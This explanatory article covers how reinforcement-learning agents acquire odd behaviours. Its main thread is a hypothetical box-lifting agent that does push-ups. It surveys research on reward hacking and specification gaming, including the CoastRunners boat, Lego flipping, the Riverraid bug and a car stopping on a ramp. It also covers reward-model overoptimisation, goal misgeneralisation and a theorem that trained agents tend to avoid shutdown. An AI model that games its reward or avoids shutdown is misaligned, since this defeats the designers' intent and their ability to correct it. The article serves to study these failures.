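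A character that jumped on the spot or circled its opponent might have survived just as well as one that paced. If so, moving helped the agent earn reward but the kind of movement made no difference, and chance could have settled the agent on pacing. Many odd behaviours may similarly combine a useful part with an arbitrary one. Gwern also called running out the clock a classic reward hack, and the developer agreed, although whether it is one depends on whether the designer minds the agent winning this way.

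### Mistaking a means for an end

An agent may do push-ups before nearly every lift only because they help it lift. If so, it should stop doing them once it learns a better way to prepare, whereas it should continue if the push-ups themselves earn reward. An observer who assumes that push-ups are the agent's goal could therefore predict its behaviour wrongly.

People's choices can be misread in the same way, which matters when a program learns its reward from them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook them more often, but in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

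Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show how much harm the confusion can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step in that state, it has a small probability ε of moving to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

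Say M is 100 and the agent needs 98 steps on average to leave the common state. A full round then takes 100 steps and yields a reward of 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose somebody mistakes the instrumental goal for something valuable in itself and changes its reward from −1 to 5. A full round now yields 1.05 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step. Training on this reward would therefore favour an agent that stays there forever. Under the true reward, that agent gets −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment.

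Marklund and colleagues prove that a much slighter confusion can have the same effect. They write r for the true reward and V* for the value of a state, which is the future reward that an ideal agent can expect from there, relative to its long-run average. A mistaken reward r̂ confuses the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

For any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under r̂ is to stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

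A common method of learning rewards can produce this mistake. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and a program works out which reward would explain their choices, assuming that they judge only what happens in the clips. If they also think about where each clip leads, a program with unlimited comparisons between single steps learns V* instead of r.

Marklund and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. But they acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real environments.

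The trap requires a goal that the agent can rarely reach and a means to it that the agent can repeat at will. The box-lifting agent is fairly safe because its episodes are short. If a push-up takes 8 steps, the agent could do five more by skipping the 40-step lift. With a mistaken reward of 0.01 per push-up, it would gain 0.05 but lose the 0.82 that the lift is worth. Skipping the lift would be worthwhile only if the reward exceeded 0.16 per push-up.

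### Means that serve almost any end

Some behaviours help with so many goals that researchers have tried to predict them without knowing which goal the agent has. In this literature, power-seeking means taking actions that keep many options open. The standard example is avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is switched off can do little to achieve any goal.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether this still holds after training has shaped the agent's goal. They assume the agent has learned a goal that assigns a reward to each state, and that this goal is drawn at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. It can't get back from there to any state it visited in training.

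The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Turner and Tadepalli and works by swapping rewards. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 5 for the shutdown state, which the agent can visit only once, and 0.2 for another new state, where it can stay indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.2 and staying worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training behaviour just as well, because neither state occurred in training.

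If there are n states that the agent can keep revisiting, every goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9. The result requires finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a discount factor close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions, along with the random draw and the assumption that the agent has a goal at all, and call for work on how likely the assumptions are to hold. The result depends heavily on the random draw, since a real training procedure may favour some goals over others.

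Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't predict push-ups. The argument works because shutdown cuts the agent off from states it could otherwise revisit. Neither push-ups nor standing still cuts it off from anything, since it can lift the box after either, so swapping rewards gives no reason to expect one more than the other. The theorem is also about new situations, whereas the agent does its push-ups in training. Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that fit what the agent already does in training, so their proof takes any push-ups as given.

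## When does the reward pay for something other than the task?

If the agent gets a reward of 1 for lifting the box and 0 otherwise, push-ups can increase its reward only by helping it lift the box. Few rewards are that simple. Designers add bonuses to speed up learning, reward a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing they want, or train the agent in a simulator with faulty physics. Any of these can let a useless or harmful behaviour increase the reward, and training will then strengthen that behaviour just as it strengthens a good grip.

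This is reward hacking, or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they had collected around 60 examples. An agent can meet this definition without any representation of cheating. Push-ups are reward hacking if they raise the reward while the success rate falls, but if they raise the success rate, they are instrumental behaviour and serve the designer's purpose, however odd they look.

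### Scores that stand in for the goal

Designers often can't write their goal as a formula, so they reward a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping raises the bottom face exactly as high as stacking does, and it is much easier. Krakovna and colleagues note that the reward should also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, and that designers easily miss one of these criteria.

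The reward in the boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) has a similar flaw. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progressing along it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, but the agent circled a lagoon where three targets reappear after being hit, timing its laps to hit each one as it returned. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

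Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat's points as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI treats the score as a proxy. Both descriptions fit, depending on whether one sees the targets as encouragement on the way to the finish or as a measure of a good race. In either case, the agent could keep earning points by circling only because the targets reappeared. If each target had given points only once, the agent would have had to continue along the course to earn more.

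### What a push-up can earn

Suppose the designers of the box-lifting agent worry that it will never learn to stand up. They add a shaping reward of 0.01 whenever the torso rises and charge nothing when it sinks. They have also programmed the simulator so that exercise tires the agent. Ten push-ups, which take half of the wait, reduce its success rate from 80% to 75%. The expected rewards are

- standing still: 0.80
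- ten push-ups: 0.75 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.85

Both agents earn about the same for rising during the lift itself, so the comparison leaves that out.

The 0.05 difference in reward favours push-ups, so training makes them more frequent. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, and ignoring random steps, the agent goes from 50% push-ups to 90% in about 2,700 episodes. If each push-up lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, twenty earn even more reward than ten, because 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. The agent therefore gets worse at lifting boxes while its reward rises steadily.

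Lowering the bonus below 0.005 per push-up would help, because the agent would then lose more reward from tiredness than it gained from the bonus. But to choose that number, the designers would need to know how much reward the agent loses from tiredness. In an ordinary simulator, where exercise doesn't tire the agent, any bonus above zero makes push-ups worthwhile.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and didn't punish it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent received a reward for the part of each lap when it was approaching the goal and no punishment for the part when it was riding away.

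Even a tiny bonus can have this effect if the agent can collect it all the time. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a video game in which two teams of three compete on roller skates. A team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score. It received a reward of 2 for every point scored, and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for every checkpoint passed. The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the arena's walls, so they gave the ball carrier up to 0.003, depending on how high on the wall it was. The agents soon stopped playing the game and stayed on the wall.

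Collecting the payments could be the better choice even though one point was worth as much as 667 payments at the full rate, because the payments began at once, while scoring required a long series of successful moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an endless stream of full-rate payments is worth more than a point that lies more than about 190 decisions ahead, even if the agent is certain to score it.

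A bonus for passing the ball failed in the same way. Yet wall skating and coordinated passes developed consistently when Iskander and colleagues rewarded only checkpoints and scoring, and the agents used the walls to avoid their opponents. The developers had been rewarding behaviour that already helped the agents win.

### A bonus that cancels out

The bonus for push-ups and the bonus for riding towards the goal both pay for progress without charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to repair this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

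F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the box-lifting agent, let the potential be 0 when the torso is near the floor and 0.01 when the arms are straight. There is no discounting, so γ is 1. Pushing up earns 0.01 − 0 = 0.01, and sinking back earns 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. One push-up earns nothing, and neither do ten. It doesn't matter how many simulation steps a push-up takes, because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

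(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

At the end of a push-up the torso is back where it started, so Φₙ = Φ₀ and the sum is zero.

The factor γ makes the terms cancel even when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent needs one step to push up and one to sink back. It earns 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 on the first step. On the second it earns −0.01, which is discounted to −0.0099 because it comes one step later.

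Klassen illustrates the difference with a simplified bicycle problem, in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back gives −4 instead of −1. The two steps then give −2 in total, the same as with no bonus.

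Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds in general. If the shaping reward has the form above, every policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof, as Klassen presents it, uses the value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same. A similar equation holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

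The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, so a bonus for how the agent reached a state doesn't qualify unless the state records it. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and the potential of that end state must be 0. The last condition is easy to overlook. If the box-lifting episode stops after 200 steps, an agent that is upright at that moment keeps its 0.01, whether or not it has lifted the box. Setting the final potential to 0 subtracts that 0.01.

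The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, not the result of a particular training run. If push-ups don't affect the lift, they are as good as standing still, with or without shaping, and the agent can still drift into them. The theorem only rules out the shaping reward itself making push-ups the better choice. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that for several learning algorithms, such shaping amounts to starting with different estimates of each action's value. This can help or hinder learning at the start without changing which policies are optimal.

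The most helpful potential would be the true value of each state under optimal behaviour. Designers don't know this value, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and every step gives a reward of −1, so a reasonable estimate is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For the agent that gets tired, the ideal potential would fall by 0.005 with every push-up, because each push-up reduces the chance of lifting the box by that much. It would not depend on the height of the torso.

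### Faults in the simulator

A reward can describe the task perfectly and still lead to reward hacking if the simulator is faulty. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was being trained to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The seekers that rode boxes in the hide-and-seek game also exploited unrealistic physics. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents in the Atari game Riverraid that were rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, so they collected a high reward without ever meeting an enemy.

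The box-lifting simulator could have a similar bug that makes the agent's hands grip better than they should after repeated contact with the floor. Push-ups would then raise the success rate to 90% in the simulator, but on a real robot they would reduce it to 75%. Every test in the simulator would confirm that the push-ups are instrumental, so the designers would discover the mistake only on the real robot.

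*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this case. Two models of how an environment works are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, as the faulty simulator and the real world do with push-ups and standing still. The paper proves that for large sets of policies such reversals are essentially unavoidable, unless the models rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies as equally good. It also shows that every such reversal can be restated as a reward-hacking problem with a suitable second reward, but that some reward-hacking problems have no counterpart in a faulty simulator.

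### Bonuses for surprise

Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for results that a second network fails to predict. One such bonus led Groth and colleagues' humanoid to its ground exercises. Balancing on one foot is harder to predict than standing still, so the bonus tends to favour behaviour that human viewers also find impressive. A simulated robot arm that received only this bonus learned to pick up cubes, carry them around and balance them on their edges.

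These skills don't last, because the bonus for a movement shrinks as the predictions improve. Some other movement then brings a larger bonus, and learning it overwrites the old one in the same policy network.

Suppose that the box-lifting agent first earns a novelty bonus of 0.10 for ten push-ups, that the bonus halves every 1,000 episodes, and that tiredness still subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The push-ups raise the total reward until episode 1,000 and lower it afterwards. If we ignore the random steps, an agent that starts by doing push-ups in 50% of episodes reaches a peak of about 63% and is back at 50% by episode 2,300. Without the tiredness penalty, nothing would reverse the bonus's effect as it faded, and the agent could keep doing push-ups long after they had stopped being new.

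Groth and colleagues suggest saving the skills before they disappear. They took five random snapshots of the robot arm's behaviour during exploration and made them available to an agent learning to lift a red cube. The agent learned about as fast as it did with a hand-designed series of shaping rewards. Snapshots from the middle of the exploration phase helped most.

### When can't an agent hack a proxy?

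In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there is even one pair of policies, π and π′, where π earns more true reward but π′ earns more proxy reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the owner likes that set at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to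 the owner, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Safe proxies are much rarer for a neural network than for the cleaning robot, which has only eight plans to choose from, because a network can change its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts. The box-lifting agent, for example, gets a bonus of 0.01 per push-up. If its policy has a success rate of x and averages n push-ups per episode, the true reward is x and the proxy is x + 0.01n. A slight change to the policy might add 0.1 push-ups per episode on average and lower the success rate by 0.0005. The proxy then rises by 0.001 − 0.0005 = 0.0005, and the true reward falls by the same amount. For any positive bonus, however small, some change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

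Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove a more general result. If the available policies include all small variations of some policy, and the true reward doesn't rate all the policies the same, then an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets also leave room for small variations. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which preserves their order.

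Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding a condition to exclude a rare case, in which the average visit counts of all the policies lie on one line.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts any reversal, even one that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank a policy that solves climate change too low, but Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that their definition may be too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and proposes another. The theorem still shows that designers can't expect a proxy to be safe just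 because it omits only minor details. They have to limit the policies the agent can learn or the amount of training, or check the finished policy by other means.

### Higher reward, worse results

Pan and colleagues tested how often such a reversal occurs in training by building nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some replaced a quantity with a related one, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

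In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car on a ramp that had to merge with human drivers on a highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the car's passengers stayed on the ramp. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

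A strong correlation between proxy and true reward gives little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes per policy and found reward hacking even where it was clearly positive. For example, suppose the box-lifting agent does ten push-ups in every episode. It earns 1.10 when it lifts the box and 0.10 when it fails, so reward and success are perfectly correlated across these episodes. The harm becomes visible only when this policy is compared with one that doesn't do push-ups.

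Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance rises and then falls as a model trains on a learned proxy. Language models often train on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the language model's answers.

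At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising and the true score fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the trained policy had moved from its starting point, using the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At distance d, the gain in true score was approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

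where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = exp(α/β). The best stopping point therefore lies at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which training has undone all its benefit, whatever the values of α and β.

The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. The formula for the true score was then d(α − βd), which peaks halfway to the point where it falls back to zero. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

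Simple noise doesn't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus an independent random error with the same variance, and both are normally distributed around zero. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected true score of 1. Selecting for high proxy scores therefore still raises the true score, but only half as much as the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error. For instance, it might systematically overrate some answers that become common only after long training.

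Gao and colleagues differ from Pan and colleagues on whether larger agents do more damage. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the larger model's true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its two scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both already capable, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the traffic task, larger networks could find a strategy that small ones could not, and there may have been no such threshold between the two language models.

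Later work supports the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. But the true score was again a stand-in, in this case GPT-4's judgement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the part of the curve where a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true one.

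### Can a language model write a better reward?

People design faulty rewards so often that researchers have begun to leave the work to language models. In the Eureka system (2023), a language model writes several reward functions as code, an agent trains on each, and the language model revises the best one using the numerical results. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which GPT-5, which can process images, examines recordings of the trained agent and describes the agent's mistakes.

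One of their tasks resembles the box-lifting example. A simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and gently push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package. With an early reward from the new system, it leaned its torso against the package and shoved. This agent succeeded every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for how well its behaviour matched the instructions. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package and rewrote the code to reward forward movement only while both hands were in contact. After further revisions the score reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for a reward written by people.

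Across four humanoid tasks, the new system scored an average of 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards. Its success rate was only 0.42, slightly below Eureka's but far above the 0.08 for human-written rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the instruction scores were close, at 0.95 for the new system and 0.87 for Eureka. Numerical feedback alone seems to be enough when there are few ways to succeed, but it can't distinguish a thrown package from a pushed one if both arrive.

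The scores for following instructions are also a proxy, because another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned them based on five videos per policy. The system selects rewards using GPT-5's judgements of similar videos, so any flaw that both models miss would inflate the scores.

Some old faults also remain. In a basketball task, the agent had to catch the ball and then throw it into the basket, but the reward for catching consistently discouraged it from exploring throws. The method also requires a lot of training, because each candidate reward needs its own run, and the humanoid tasks used eight candidates in each of five rounds. A model that processes the videos would probably detect idle push-ups, but whether it removed them would depend on the instructions, and few people who ask a robot to lift a box specify what it should do beforehand.

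## Why do habits from training persist where they no longer help?

An agent can behave badly even if its reward has no flaw. Training adjusts a policy only in the situations the agent encounters. In any other situation, the network still outputs an action, but that action has never been tested against the reward.

### Equal in training, different elsewhere

Suppose again that push-ups raise the agent's success rate from 80% to 82% in its training environment, where the lock always opens after 160 steps. The agent's policy could be to do push-ups while the lock is closed, or to do them for the first 160 steps regardless of the lock. In training, both policies produce the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either.

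The designers then move the agent to a warehouse where the boxes are never locked, push-ups don't help, and every step until the end of the lift costs 0.002. The expected rewards are

- push-ups while the lock is closed: 0.80 − 40 × 0.002 = 0.72
- push-ups for 160 steps: 0.80 − 200 × 0.002 = 0.40

The training reward was correct. It was given only for lifted boxes, and push-ups did help to lift them. Yet the agent that relies on the number of steps misses nearly half of the reward it could get.

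Poor results in the warehouse don't correct the habit, because designers usually stop changing an agent's parameters before they deploy it. If they kept training it there, the habit would fade. The agent would go from 99% push-ups to 50% in about 3,400 episodes, by the same calculation as for the small penalty on useless push-ups.

Several solutions can do equally well in training but differ elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which solution the agent learns depends partly on chance and partly on the network's inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others.

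Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world where it earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. When the agent was then run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

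Walking robots have the same problem. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) compare two gaits for a four-legged robot: crouching, and stomping with its body high and its feet lifted well off the ground. Both work on flat ground, but only the crouching robot can pass under obstacles and only the stomping robot can climb stairs. Body height also makes little difference to energy use on flat ground. Trotting at 2 metres per second took about 56 joules per second with the body at 20 cm and 52 with it at 40 cm.

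Ordinary training teaches a legged robot only one gait, which may work poorly on other ground. Margolis and Agrawal instead trained a policy that accepts eight extra numbers, such as body height and stepping frequency, and rewarded the robot for matching them. The robot had trained only on flat ground, but an operator could get it up stairs by changing its gait. This works only if one of the available gaits suits the new ground and somebody finds it.

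### How a routine replaces the cue it depended on

An agent may go by the number of steps even when it can see the lock. It can learn to use the right cue and then stop using it as its behaviour becomes more regular. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the cause policy confounding, because the policy itself makes a harmless cue coincide with reward.

In one of their environments, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gets 1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. It can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it. Training then goes through four stages:

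1. The agent wanders about, so its location reveals nothing about the signal. It has to remember the colour to choose correctly.
2. It learns to go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and to follow a separate path to each goal.
3. Its location now predicts the right goal as well as its memory does, because it is on the upper path only after a green signal.
4. Nearly all new training data comes from these two paths. Remembering the signal after the first move no longer earns anything, and the network stops using it.

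Suppose the agent takes the path that matches its signal with probability q. If it then goes by location alone, it reaches the right goal with probability q, whereas with the memory it can always do so. The wrong goal gives 2 less reward than the right one, so the memory is worth 2(1 − q) per episode, ignoring the step penalty. That is 1 when q = 0.5, 0.02 when q = 0.99 and 0 when q = 1, at which point the memory is reward-neutral and can drift away.

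Suau and colleagues define confounding by comparing what the agent observes under its policy π with what would happen if somebody intervened. They write do(·) for setting a variable by force:

R^π(green goal) = 1, but R^π(do(green goal)) = ±1

Under its own policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so it always gets a reward of 1. If somebody put the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, its reward would be 1 or −1. A representation of the situation is confounded if such an intervention changes the reward or the next situation that the representation predicts.

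Suau and colleagues tested the agents by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made them slip from one path to the other. They had trained some agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's episodes. These agents first got better at the icy maze, then worse as they settled on their two paths. After slipping, they could no longer choose the right goal.

The researchers also swapped the colour in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the maze. The effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, so the agent had learned to use the signal there and later stopped using it. Agents trained with DQN, a method that also learns from stored experience, still managed the icy maze when they stored 100,000 steps, but got worse when they stored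 only 10,000.

The same could happen to the box-lifting agent. Early in training, its push-ups are irregular and it has to check the lock. Later it always does twenty push-ups of eight steps each, and the lock is always open after the twentieth. An agent with memory can then rely on the push-ups alone instead of checking the lock. If the lock opens early, the agent will still finish its set first.

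A related failure can occur in training that uses no reward. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student's account of training a household robot on demonstrations, describes a policy that relied on the robot's joint positions to continue the current movement. It never learned to start one, so the robot mostly jittered in place. The remedy was to hide the joint positions for part of the training.

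### The coin at the end of the level

In the T-maze, the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading coincidence, but designers can also build one into the training world. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this deliberately in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

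When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still handling the enemies and obstacles competently. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking, where the agent scores well on a faulty reward, because the reward here was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

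The success rate alone can hide the problem. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun (2023)* reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it, so it probably got most coins by accidentally running into them.

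Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. In another game, where a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, they varied the cheese's position only within a region around the upper right corner. Going to the corner was still a good start when the cheese was always near it, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

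A third game is closer to the push-ups, because the habit starts out useful. The agent needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

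### Is it a habit or a goal?

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these agents learn. A habit is a fixed response to a cue, whatever the result, whereas an agent with a goal changes its movements as needed to reach the same result. The two look alike as long as the usual movements work, so telling them apart requires a situation where those movements fail. Designers could put the box-lifting agent on ice, where push-ups are impossible. The agent will probably keep slipping if the push-ups are a habit, but if they are a goal, it should crawl to dry ground and do them there.

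Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict a recorded path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over devices d, which are fixed rules for responding to the current observation. The weights η measure how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

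Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on paths they had constructed in a grid. The calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the old location of a goal that had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route. The definition therefore separates clear cases, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

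In CoinRun, a simpler test showed what the agent was heading for. When the wall at the end of the level was made permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so it was going right rather than to the wall. But the network that estimated future reward during training had learned to give its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

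This test still can't distinguish a goal of getting further right from a habit of pressing right and jumping over whatever is in the way. A level with a dead end would be more informative, because the agent would have to go left first to get further right.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour can be viewed as pursuing that goal well, whether or not the agent represents the goal or desires it. They also require that the agent could have pursued the intended goal, which they test by asking whether a little extra training would be enough to make it do so.

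One of their examples shows why it matters whether an agent stays competent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected more penalties than it would have by standing still, even though its observations included the penalties.

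### Would more varied training solve the problem?

The results so far suggest that habits persist only because the training was too narrow, which more varied training could easily fix. Placing coins randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, and the shield-collecting agent's successor, trained on 100-step episodes, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes. If the designers of the box-lifting agent had varied the lock and how much reward the agent lost by waiting, it would have had to learn when push-ups are worthwhile.

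But variety helps only if it includes situations that separate the habit from the intended behaviour. The original CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Designers can break a coincidence they know about, but they may not have noticed it. Policy confounding makes coincidences harder to notice, because they appear only once the agent has a routine.

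Random actions can help in that case. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, PPO kept working in the icy maze. The same noise wasn't enough in a task where the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training the agent had always started next to the key, but the test put it near the door without the key. The noise probably fell short because an agent that starts beside the key seldom reaches the door without picking it up, even when some of its steps are random.

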